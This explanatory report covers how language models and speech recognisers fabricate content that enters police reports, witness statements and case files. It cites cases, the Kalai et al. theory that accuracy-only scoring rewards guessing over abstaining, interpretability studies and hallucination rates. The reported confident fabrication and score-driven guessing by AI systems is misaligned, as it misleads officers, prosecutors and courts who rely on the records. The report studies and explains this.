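# Confident fabrication by language models and how the errors persist in investigative records

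## What an investigative record is and where language models enter it

Large language models are programs that generate text, and they power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. Police forces in several countries use them to look up information, help turn recordings into documents, and draft statements and reports. The models sometimes produce false sentences in the same fluent, assured style as true ones. These sentences can end up in an investigative record, which is any document in a case file that later readers rely on, such as an officer's notes, a transcript, an intelligence report, a witness statement, a police report or a case summary.

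In a 2026 Australian test, police found an error in a report by Draft One, which drafts police reports from body camera audio. Fradella and White (2026) recount the test in *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn’t save time*, citing an ABC News report from October of that year. The draft included a claim that someone with a hidden firearm had "previously made threats against" a woman's life, but on the footage she said there had been no threats. Police were trying the tool on a past case, so the error had no consequences. In a live case, a reported earlier threat to kill could affect whether police make an arrest, what the charge is and whether bail is granted.

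### How a language model produces text

A language model works by repeated prediction. Its developers train it on a very large body of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Over billions of such adjustments, the model learns detailed statistical patterns in language, including a great deal of factual knowledge. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions.

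When an officer uses the finished model, it receives a prompt containing the officer's instruction and any material supplied with it, such as an interview transcript. The model calculates probabilities for the next token, the software picks a token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the draft is complete. Suppose a draft has reached the words "the suspect left in a". "Car" and "vehicle" will have high probabilities because police reports often continue that way. If the transcript mentions a van, "van" will become much more likely. The transcript usually changes the probabilities a lot, but it does not guarantee that the draft will match it.

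Some products add retrieval, in which the software first fetches documents, for instance from the web, and places them in the prompt. The model still generates text in the same way. Thorne notes in *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* that a model does not establish whether something is true before producing it. He adds that asking the model how it reached an answer may not help, since the explanation may also be generated text rather than a record of the original process.

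The resulting errors are usually called "hallucinations" and occasionally "confabulations", but each term covers several kinds of fault that need different checks.

A *fabrication* is content that a model states as fact although nothing in its source or in the world supports it. The Turkish technology site DonanımHaber reports in *Yapay zeka ABD polisine bela oldu* that prosecutors in King County, Washington, announced they would not accept AI-assisted police reports, partly because the drafts sometimes placed officers at scenes they had never attended.

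A *factuality error* is a statement that is false about the world. For example, when West Midlands Police prepared material on a proposed ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters at a match in November 2025, they used information from Copilot about disorder at an earlier match that, as Thorne recounts, never took place.

A *faithfulness error* is a statement that departs from the material the model was given. The Australian draft contains one, because it has a threat where the recording has a denial.

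These categories overlap. The match that never happened was also a fabrication, and a phantom officer in a report is both false and unfaithful to the recording. But a draft can also have one kind of error without the other. If a witness says that a car was blue when it was red, a draft that says "blue" is faithful but false, and a draft that says "red" is true but unfaithful. An officer can find a faithfulness error by comparing the draft with the recording, but that comparison won't show that the witness was wrong, and it can't check a claim about a football match that came from a web search.

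### From the first call to the sentence

In England and Wales a case usually begins with a call handler, who types an incident log while the caller is speaking. The officers who attend read the log on the way, then make notes, record video and enter a crime report. One of them may also write the witness's statement, which is normal practice. *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) explains that officers may write a statement from what a witness tells them, even over the telephone, provided that it accurately gives the witness's own uninfluenced account and that the witness reads it or hears it read, signs it and declares it true. Witnesses therefore often sign statements worded by an officer.

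When police arrest a suspect, they record the interview, and an investigator writes summaries of the interview and of the whole case. In more serious cases these go to a lawyer at the Crown Prosecution Service, who decides on the charge from the file without having met the witnesses or, in many cases, played the full interview. Before the first hearing, the prosecution sends the defence an outline of its case, and a solicitor may advise on a guilty plea from little more than that. The prosecution must also disclose relevant material to the defence, including material it does not rely on. A police officer lists and describes these unused items, and the prosecutor works largely from the descriptions.

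At a trial, witnesses normally attend and answer questions, although the two sides can agree to have a statement read out instead. After a guilty plea, there is usually no such questioning. The judge hears the prosecutor's account of the facts, which comes from the file, and may also read a victim personal statement (the victim's description of the harm) and a probation officer's report.

The American process relies more heavily on a single document, the police report. A dispatcher logs the emergency call, and a patrol officer goes to the scene and writes an incident or arrest report, which a supervisor approves. The ACLU (2024), a civil-liberties organisation, notes that this report is often the only official account of what happened. After an arrest without a warrant, a judicial officer must decide promptly, normally within 48 hours, whether there was probable cause (reasonable grounds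 to believe the person committed an offence). In Maricopa County, Arizona, a court commissioner makes that decision from the officer's written narrative. ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* describes two such narratives from 2026 that were written with the help of AI tools.

A prosecutor then reads the police reports and decides whether to file charges. Detectives add supplementary reports, and may draw on the first report in a sworn application for a search warrant. The defence receives the reports through discovery, the American counterpart of disclosure, at a time that varies by state. Most convictions follow guilty pleas, which the lawyers negotiate using the police report. At trial, rules of evidence generally keep the report itself from the jury, but the officer can reread it to refresh a memory that may be a year old. A probation officer who prepares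 a presentence report for the judge often takes the account of the offence from the police report.

A handover occurs whenever a record, or a summary of it, passes to a person or agency that did not witness the events. A contested case in either country involves at least half a dozen handovers. The officer at the scene can check a draft against memory, but the prosecutor, the defence lawyer and the judge can check it only against other documents, or against a recording if one exists and someone has time to play it.

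### Where models now enter the file

Police can use models before a case exists, when they search for background information. The West Midlands material belonged to this stage. It was intelligence for a decision about a football crowd and was meant to prevent offences.

The Australian Federal Police list transcription and translation among their uses of AI, together with limited use of a large language model, mainly to process large volumes of data, according to *Australian Federal Police* (2026) from APS AI Tracker, a site that follows Australian agencies' published statements on AI. Unlike a chatbot, transcription software predicts text from sound, but its output is still a best guess at the words. A language model that later summarises the transcript has no access to the sound and will treat a misheard word as what the witness said.

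Police reports are the most visible use of language models. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* distinguishes products by their input. Some have the officer type in the relevant facts, others interview the officer aloud, and the most ambitious work from body-camera recordings, without directly involving the officer until the draft appears. The input matters for provenance, the information that shows where a statement came from and who or what wrote it. Typed facts come from the officer's memory, whereas a body-camera draft comes from whatever the microphone picked up, and the officer then adopts it as a first-person account.

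General-purpose chatbots have also been used for the same documents, with less planning. At least one federal agent used ChatGPT in preparing a use-of-force report during immigration operations in Chicago, according to Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?* (2026). In England and Wales, several forces began using commercial AI tools for court statements before anyone had fully assessed them, IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements* (2026) reported in June, citing the Financial Times. Alex Murray, who heads the new national centre Police.AI, said he had stepped in to stop some of these projects.

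The same centre is building tools to prepare and check case files, the documents prosecutors use to decide on charges. According to Thorne, pilots are planned for 2026 and a national rollout for 2027. If that goes ahead, a model could summarise a file containing statements and transcripts that other models helped produce.

### How many police forces use them

The best-known figures come from Axon, the American company that makes Draft One. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Writes the Police Report* (2026), Axon launched the product in April 2024 and by September 2026 was reporting its use at roughly 600 police departments and in about 600,000 reports. The company also estimated, from its own customer surveys, that Draft One had saved officers 300,000 hours. Outsiders have little means of checking these figures. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, found no meaningful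 way to audit how departments use Draft One.

The United States has around 18,000 law enforcement agencies, so 600 would be about one in thirty. The share of officers with access could be quite different, because a few large departments would have more officers than hundreds of small ones. The Federation of American Scientists notes that about three quarters of agencies have fewer than 25 officers. Axon's count also leaves out officers who paste notes into a chatbot and competing products such as Truleo, which an Arizona state trooper used for one of the narratives in Maricopa County.

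Departments differ in which reports they let officers draft with AI. Fortune (2024) reported in August that Oklahoma City did not allow Draft One for arrests, felonies or violent crimes, while Lafayette, Indiana, and Fort Collins, Colorado, allowed it for any type of report. More recent adopters have started with serious cases. Phoenix's pilot, which runs from October 1 to December 31, 2026, includes a family investigations bureau and an assaults unit, according to ABC15's *Phoenix police launch AI pilot program using body-worn camera audio* (2026). Unpublished's *RCMP quietly testing AI-drafted reports from body camera audio* (2026) reported that the RCMP, Canada's national police force, was testing Draft One by April 2026.

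There seems to be no comparable count for England and Wales. Murray said in June 2026 that all forces had a good policy on Copilot, which suggests that access is widespread but doesn't show how many statements or summaries officers have used it for. According to the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC, 2026), which investigates serious complaints against police, Derbyshire Constabulary authorised Copilot in May 2025 for drafting reports and summarising information, on condition that officers entered no operational, sensitive or personal data. Read literally, that condition rules out summarising a real witness interview. LBC's *Junior police officers told to 'do their own legwork'* reports that London Assembly member Marina Ahmad found, in a review of the Metropolitan Police, that no legislation specifically governs police use of AI in Britain.

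### Honest error, careless reliance and deliberate falsification

The false threat in the Australian draft could have reached a real file in more than one way. An officer might have checked the draft against the footage and misheard a quiet denial, which would be an honest error. An officer might have signed the draft without checking it, which would be careless. Or an officer might have known there were no threats and told the software to include some, which would be falsifying evidence. The sentence in the file would be the same in each case, so a prosecutor could not tell from reading it which had happened.

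Deliberate misuse has produced the most striking cases so far. In *R v Jerome Gibson*, decided in September 2026, the Court of Appeal dealt with an officer who had uploaded a victim's interview transcript to Copilot and asked for the most "tear-jerking" personal statement possible, one that would place the offence in a higher sentencing category. Dolan and Hill report that the sentencing judge had relied only on facts the victim had given in interview. The court condemned the officer's request. The model did what the officer asked and may not have invented anything.

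A more serious allegation concerns a Derbyshire police officer, who is under criminal investigation over claims of fabricating evidence with AI. The case is thought to be the first of its kind in Britain, according to Beschizza (2026) in *British police officer accused of using AI to fabricate evidence*. Thorne adds that several rape convictions are under review and that no charges have been brought.

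Careless reliance is harder to see because the signed document looks like any other. Eric Atstupenas, general counsel to the Massachusetts Chiefs of Police Association, told police executives in October 2026 that an officer may check the first few drafts closely but, after dozens that seem accurate, stop reading carefully enough to notice an invented fact. According to Police1, he argued that what begins as an honest mistake becomes a question of the officer's credibility once the officer has signed without an adequate review. His account is a lawyer's warning rather than a measurement, but it describes how a conscientious person could drift from honest error into carelessness without deciding to.

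An officer can break a force's rules on AI without putting anything false in a record, for example by pasting a witness's interview into a forbidden tool that returns an accurate summary. Following the rules also doesn't guarantee that the officer's report is accurate. The IOPC wrote to police chiefs in October 2026 to warn that where forces had not made clear what they allowed, officers could commit misconduct unknowingly, believing they were doing the right thing by speeding up a process. At the time, it was running two investigations into alleged gross misconduct involving AI and knew of others that forces were handling or had completed locally.

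## Why language models state falsehoods fluently and confidently

A language model can state a falsehood even when told to answer only if it knows. In May 2025 researchers gave DeepSeek-V3 that instruction and asked it for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Kalai. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the way developers train models on text makes some false answers almost certain, and that later training fails to remove them because the usual tests reward models for guessing, even when the guess is unlikely to be right. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. A revised version with new experiments appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

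### Why training on true text still produces false text

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns from a very large collection of text. False statements in the collection can reappear in the model's output, but Kalai and colleagues prove that removing them all would not be enough to prevent errors. Their proof connects writing valid text with the simpler task of telling valid text from false text. If nobody can tell valid statements from false ones about a certain kind of fact, a model that writes about such facts will make errors.

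In the proof, V is the set of valid texts, which includes true statements and "I don't know", and E is the set of plausible texts that contain an error. The proof assumes that both sets are finite, and |V| and |E| are their sizes. The training text follows a probability distribution p, which gives no probability to anything in E because the proof also assumes error-free training data. The trained model has its own distribution q, where q(x) is the probability that it will produce the text x. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability that q gives to the texts in E.

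Now imagine an exam in which every item is a text and the task is to mark it valid or false. Half the items come from the training distribution p, and half are a random selection from E. The model's probabilities supply a marking rule: mark x valid if q(x) is greater than 1/|E|, and false otherwise. The share of items that this rule gets wrong is err_iiv, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid". The theorem is:

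err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The quantity δ (delta) measures a mismatch between the model and its training text. For the texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, δ is the difference between their share of the model's output and their share of the training text.

The factor of 2 comes from how the rule can fail. If it accepts a false text, that text adds 1/(2|E|) to err_iiv, its share of the exam. The same text adds more than 1/|E| to err, at least twice as much, because the rule accepts only texts that the model would produce with a probability above 1/|E|. The rule may also reject a valid text because the model gives it too little probability. If δ is small, the model puts about as much total probability on such unlikely texts as the training data does. Valid texts can account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, and the rest goes to errors.

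For example, a question about a person's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". If the rule gets 10% of a birthday exam wrong, the model must state false birthdays at least 0.2 − 2/364 − δ of the time, or about 19.5% minus δ.

Pretraining tends to keep δ small, which matters because the bound is weak when δ is large. Training minimises cross-entropy, the average of −log q(x) over the training text. Cross-entropy is high when the model gives low probability to text that actually occurs. If δ were large, training could lower the cross-entropy by scaling the probabilities of one group of texts up or down.

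### Facts that appear only once

Language models learn spelling and grammar easily because the same patterns recur throughout the training text. They also learn the capitals of countries easily, since each appears many times. A private person's birthday is harder to learn because it may appear only once, in an obituary, and cannot be inferred from other people's birthdays.

Kalai and colleagues put a number on this for what they call arbitrary facts. They assume that each question has one correct answer, that this answer is random and independent of the answers to other questions, and that there is only one way to write it. The training data contain N examples. The singleton rate, s, is the number of questions that the data answer exactly once, divided by N. If m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, then with a probability of at least 99%:

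err ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of a sample made up of items that occurred exactly once to estimate how much the sample had missed. If many birthdays appear only once in the data, many others probably don't appear at all, and a model that has learned to complete sentences about birthdays will also complete sentences about the missing ones.

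The paper summarizes the result this way: if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% wrong. The exact bound is somewhat lower, at about 8% with a million training examples and about 19% with a billion, less δ in each case. The paper also proves that a calibrated model can reach an error rate of roughly s, so the bound is close to the best such a model could do. According to the *Nature* version, later experiments by Miranda Miao and Michael Kearns largely confirm the relationship.

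Much of what police want to know, such as a suspect's previous address or what happened outside a stadium on a particular night, may appear in a model's training data once or never. The singleton result therefore applies most directly when an officer asks a chatbot for background information. When a model drafts a report from a transcript, the facts are in the prompt, so other weaknesses matter more.

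One such weakness is a poor fit between the model and the task. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Language models process text as tokens, in this case "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", rather than individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, spelled the word and counted one D. Kalai and colleagues suspect that a poor fit also explains why models invent so many book and article references, since most real references appear many times in the training data, so the singleton rate should be low. Faulty input, such as a misheard word in a transcript, also causes errors.

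### How scoring rewards a guess

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that several of the methods developers use after pretraining reduce fabrication. But they argue that developers choose between methods and models largely by test scores, and that most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right, it scores 0.3 points on average by answering and 0 by abstaining. Guessing has the higher expected score whenever the chance of being right is above zero.

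The result changes when wrong answers lose points. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper mistakenly prints 2, which the *Nature* version corrects.) The 30% guess now scores 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points on average, while abstaining still scores 0. In general, an answer with a probability c of being right scores c − (1−c) × t/(1−t) on average, which is above zero only when c is greater than t.

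Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its marking guide an honest "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer with factual errors.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature* version, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and didn't answer the other 63.2%. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers would rank o4-mini first, even though it made more than three times as many errors. If each correct answer added a point and each error subtracted one, o4-mini would score −56.2 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini −4.8.

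GPT-5-mini's caution also depended heavily on its instructions. When the model was instructed to make its best guess and told that only correct answers would earn credit, its share of wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%, while its share of right answers rose only from 16.0% to 21.8%. So a model's test results under one set of instructions may be a poor guide to how it behaves in a product with different instructions.

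In February 2026 the team tested a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged that the two answers disagreed. The safeguard reduced errors for all four models, but it also reduced their accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 42% for GPT-5. A developer who wanted the highest accuracy would therefore leave it out. When the questions stated how errors and abstentions would be scored, the safeguard raised every model's score. At the higher penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without it, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

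This is good evidence that accuracy scores penalize an effective safeguard. It is harder to establish how far such scores have shaped any commercial model without records of the developers' decisions. Kalai and colleagues also concede that stated penalties are artificial, because people rarely specify a confidence threshold when they use a chatbot. For example, an officer asking Copilot about a football match is unlikely to include a penalty for wrong answers.

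Besides scoring, later training includes another pressure, preference training, in which people compare answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce the kind they prefer. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that people prefer responses that agree with them, and *A practical risk framework for large language model use* warns that this training makes models more likely to agree with the user. If an officer's question already contains a theory of the case, the answer may lean towards it. The effect on fabrication as a whole is less clear. Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which preference training reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, while *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes its effect on hallucination as still debated.

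### Calibration and tone

Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 of every hundred days given a 70% chance of rain. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts of GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions. After pretraining, the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the answer options closely matched how often those options were right. After reinforcement learning, the stage that includes preference training, they matched less closely.

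A likely reason is that pretraining and reinforcement learning have different objectives. In pretraining, if an answer is right 60% of the time in some context, the model does best by giving it a probability of 60%. In reinforcement learning, the reward depends on which answer the model gives, so the model can do better by raising the probability of its most likely answer towards 100%.

Even a perfectly calibrated model can fabricate. A model with no information about someone's birthday would be perfectly calibrated if it gave each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. But if it then writes a sentence such as "He was born on 7 March", the sentence is almost certainly false, and the reader does not see the low probability the model gave that date.

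A language model's confident tone is little indication that a statement is accurate, because models learn tone much more reliably than they learn facts. The phrasing of a police report recurs across thousands of examples, so a model can reproduce it whether or not the name, time or quotation in the sentence is right. Police reports also mostly state what happened without hedging, and a model that imitates them will probably leave out expressions of doubt. Right-or-wrong scoring also favors specific answers over vague ones, since "September 30" can earn a point on a question about a date and "sometime in autumn" usually can't.

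A model can also state its confidence as a number, but the number may be unreliable. In mid-2025 most models had calibration errors above 70% on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test that asks for such numbers. Kalai and colleagues point out that accurate numbers would not prevent false statements, because a model that was always wrong and always reported 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated.

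### How a familiar name can switch off a refusal

The statistical argument treats the model as a black box. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a simplified copy of it from "features", which are patterns of internal activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas or a sport. For a given prompt, they traced which features activated or suppressed others. They then strengthened or weakened features in the original model to test whether its output changed as expected.

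In one prompt, the researchers asked Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model did not recognise the name. When it ran as a plain text-completer, it answered pickleball. In the assistant role, it apologised and replied that it could find no definite record of him. The researchers traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features, which seem to be active by default when a user asks the assistant something. Features for unfamiliar names strengthened this group.

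When the prompt was about Michael Jordan instead, features for known people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and Haiku answered "basketball". The researchers strengthened the known-answer features in the prompt about Batkin, and the model named a seemingly random sport. When they weakened those features in the prompt about Jordan, the model sometimes produced hesitant words such as "Hypothetical".

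This arrangement can fail when the name is familiar but the answer is not. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. It declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher. The known-answer features were weakly active for Karpathy, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer about Karpathy too.

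A question about a famous football club's past matches could go wrong in the same way, because the club is familiar to the model even if the match is not. This is conjecture, because nobody appears to have traced Copilot's internal activity on such a question.

This evidence is limited. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to present successes. Unexpectedly, turning up the unfamiliar-name features did not make Haiku decline the question about Jordan. Most of the effects also required changes much larger than the features' normal activity. These features are probably only part of the mechanism.

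*Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* reports that Ferrando and colleagues had already found similar features in that small Google model using English prompts. The post extends their work to Arabic, where the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and the same kind of intervention still worked on this false belief. So an internal signal that an answer is known doesn't mean the answer is correct. Later notes on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describe the opposite mismatch. When a model played a child, its "I don't know" feature became more active even for a question it could normally answer.

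Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the choice between answering and abstaining in ten open models, all much smaller than the leading commercial ones. They mixed answerable questions with ones that either had no definite answer or came with text that lacked a necessary fact. Just before each model produced its first token, they compared the score of the most likely token to begin an answer with that of the most likely token to begin an abstention. The difference predicted whether the model answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

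The models carried information about which questions they could not answer. In random pairs of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the score difference leaned further towards answering on the answerable one about 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But the models still favoured an answer on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst. Some components in the earlier layers of each network built up a preference for answering. Components that favoured abstention acted later and were often too weak to reverse it.

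Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small add-on program to read the relevant components directly. It improved the choice between answering and abstaining by 12.2 percentage points and also worked on somewhat larger models. This suggests that some fabrication happens even though the model contains a signal that could be used to prevent it. The questions with a missing fact are the most similar to drafting a police report, where the transcript may not mention, for example, which way a suspect ran.

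### Whether fabrication is unavoidable

Some researchers think no amount of training will solve the problem. *The System Hallucination Scale* describes a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs. The proof represents the truth as a function that assigns a correct output to every input. It shows that for any model, there is some such function on which the model makes infinitely many errors.

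*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) objects that not every error is a hallucination, and that a model could avoid many of these errors by answering "I don't know". It also cites a proof that, with enough good data and suitable training, developers can bring the probability of hallucination as close to zero as they like. The two proofs are compatible, because a model could fail on infinitely many inputs that almost nobody would type. The paper still concludes that hallucination is inevitable, but because a model will meet conditions that its training did not cover.

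OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* takes the opposite view, arguing that models can abstain. It accepts that accuracy will never reach 100%, since some questions have no available answer. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that would never fabricate because it uses only a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. In their theorem, this system avoids errors by having a large δ, meaning that it no longer matches the statistics of ordinary text, and it also could not write a police report.

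Another objection is that the design of the models causes the falsehoods. *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025) argues that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, is designed to produce plausible text and has no built-in way to tie a claim to evidence. Kalai and colleagues reply that their theorem does not depend on the transformer or on predicting one word at a time, so a different design that fitted the same text equally well would face the same bound. Their reply is convincing for pretraining, but a system built to check each claim against evidence might still do better. The database with a calculator is a crude example of such a system.

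Theoretical work also examines what a model gives up by never making an error. It studies an algorithm that sees examples from an unknown language, defined mathematically as a set of valid strings, and must produce new valid strings. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) shows that some collections of languages are impossible to generate without errors but become possible if the algorithm may make errors at a certain rate, and that higher permitted rates make more collections possible. These languages are abstract, so the result gives no error rate for any real model, but it suggests a trade-off between avoiding errors and handling a wider range of cases.

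Drafting a police report from a recording with software involves a similar choice. If the recording doesn't reveal the colour of a car, the software can leave the colour out, insert a blank for the officer to fill, or state a colour. Only stating a colour risks fabrication, but a draft with many gaps saves the officer less time.

### How often models of 2026 fabricate and abstain

Current models have no single fabrication rate, because tests count different things. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), an independent test of factual recall in fields such as law, health and business, reports three measures. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. The net score, which runs from −100 to 100, rewards correct answers, penalises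 wrong ones and ignores refusals.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, and a net score of 46. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, about 22% of its responses were wrong and about 10% were refusals or partial answers. When it did not give the right answer, it gave a wrong one about two times in three. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. By the same arithmetic, it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. An officer looking up a fact would get fewer answers from Gemini 4 Carbon but could trust them more.

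Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. A model that knows very little can also have a low rate. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that must have declined nearly every question it could not answer. Nor are knowledgeable models necessarily cautious. Claude Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy but 15th for avoiding false answers, according to *Behold Mythos!*.

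Scores have improved quickly. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above 0 in November 2025, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. The best net score is now 54, even though the October 2026 version of the test dropped questions that had become too easy.

Developers publish their own test results in system cards, which also describe a new model's risks. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model had the best results of any Claude model tested on nearly every measure of honesty. Among other properties, Anthropic assessed whether the model avoids accepting false premises in a question, such as when an officer asks what happened at a match that never took place.

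Newer models are not always more cautious. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions when it has no access to outside sources, so it gives both more correct and more incorrect answers. In the Claude Opus 5 card, Anthropic reports a "surprising number" of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure about. By contrast, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinated markedly less than Sonnet 4.6.

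OpenAI has tested its models on prompts that resemble ordinary ChatGPT conversations, which are mostly easier than the questions in AA-Omniscience. AIgazine reports that an AI grader with web access judged 0.8% of claims by GPT-5.2, OpenAI's December 2025 model, to be incorrect, but that 5.8% of responses contained at least one major error. The rate per response is higher because each response contains many claims. For police reports, the rate per document matters more, since one false sentence can change a case.

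OpenAI's figures for later models are harder to interpret. According to Claimer's *Public evidence library*, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on medical, legal and financial prompts. *Public evidence library* notes that the test was OpenAI's own and that such results depend heavily on the choice of prompts. A percentage reduction also doesn't show how many false claims remain. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy found that the system card for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, did not always properly explain how the company had run its tests, including its internal hallucination benchmark (Fortune, 2026).

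Most of these tests cover public knowledge, but police often want to know about private individuals. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) asked a panel of models about people ranging from well known to obscure. For the least-known people, many models answered "unknown". Others always produced a confident-looking biography, even when nothing in it was true of the person.

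## Errors that begin in the source: mishearing, misattribution and poor retrieval

A language model can follow a transcript or web page closely and still write something false. The transcript may contain words nobody spoke, or attribute one person's words to another. The web page may be out of date or about someone else with the same name.

Tools that draft reports from body-camera audio typically work in stages. A speech recogniser turns the sound into words, and other software assigns the words to speakers. A language model then writes the narrative, though the same model or another may correct the transcript first. A misheard word can pass through all the stages.

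### Words that nobody spoke

Many speech recognisers work much like language models. One part converts the sound into numbers, and another predicts the text token by token from those numbers and the words it has already written. When the speech is clear, the sound largely determines the prediction. When the sound is faint, noisy or absent, the prediction depends more on which words usually follow each other, and the recogniser may write a fluent sentence that has no basis in the recording.

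Whisper, which OpenAI released in September 2022, is the best-studied example. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested it on nearly 40 hours of interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers cut the recordings into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each and ran them through Whisper in April 2023 and again in May. Invented text tended to change between runs, so they looked for segments where the two transcripts differed and had more words than the speaker had used, then checked these by hand. In one segment the speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". The first transcript went on to describe softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the second described dipping two or three sticks in egg wash.

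The researchers confirmed invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4%. Of the transcripts with invented text, 38% contained something they classed as harmful. About 19% added violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes, 13% added false names, relationships or health conditions, and 8% added phrases typical of online videos, such as "thanks for watching". In one case, Whisper correctly transcribed a speaker's sentence about someone calling the fire department to rescue a father and a cat, but added a mention of a blood-soaked stroller.

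At a rate of 1.4% per sentence, most long interviews can contain at least one invention. If the risk were independent for each sentence, an interview of 200 sentences would have about a 94% chance of containing one. The true rate in the study was probably higher than 1.4%, because the method missed any invention that was identical in both runs.

Silence in a recording seems to be part of the reason Whisper invents text. It did so in 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of segments from the control group. On average, 41% of the recording time for speakers with aphasia contained no detectable voice, compared with 15% for the control group. Segments with longer silences were also more likely to contain invented text after the researchers adjusted for age, education and other differences. A frightened, injured or drunk witness may also pause a lot, but the study did not include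 police interviews.

When the researchers ran the 187 segments again in December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, only 12 still produced invented text. They found no comparable inventions when they ran the same segments through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI, and concluded that the problem was then specific to OpenAI. But they had chosen those segments because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison would have missed any text the other services invented on different segments.

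Later tests have found the problem in other companies' recognisers. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested them on recordings that contained only noise, for which the correct transcript is empty. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each produced text for 25.2% of the files, and Funasr-ASR did so for 29.3%. The researchers' own system, which they trained to recognise when the signal was uncertain, produced text for 4.5%.

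The rate at which Whisper large-v3 produces text from recordings without speech varies widely between studies. Barański and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, examined how the type and length of a sound affect what Whisper hallucinates. Their study obtained text from 40.3% of inputs, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports 99.97% for a collection of city sounds. That rate is less alarming than it looks, because more than half of those clips produced only the word "so", which does little harm in a witness interview, and only 8.5% of the hallucinations were longer than five tokens.

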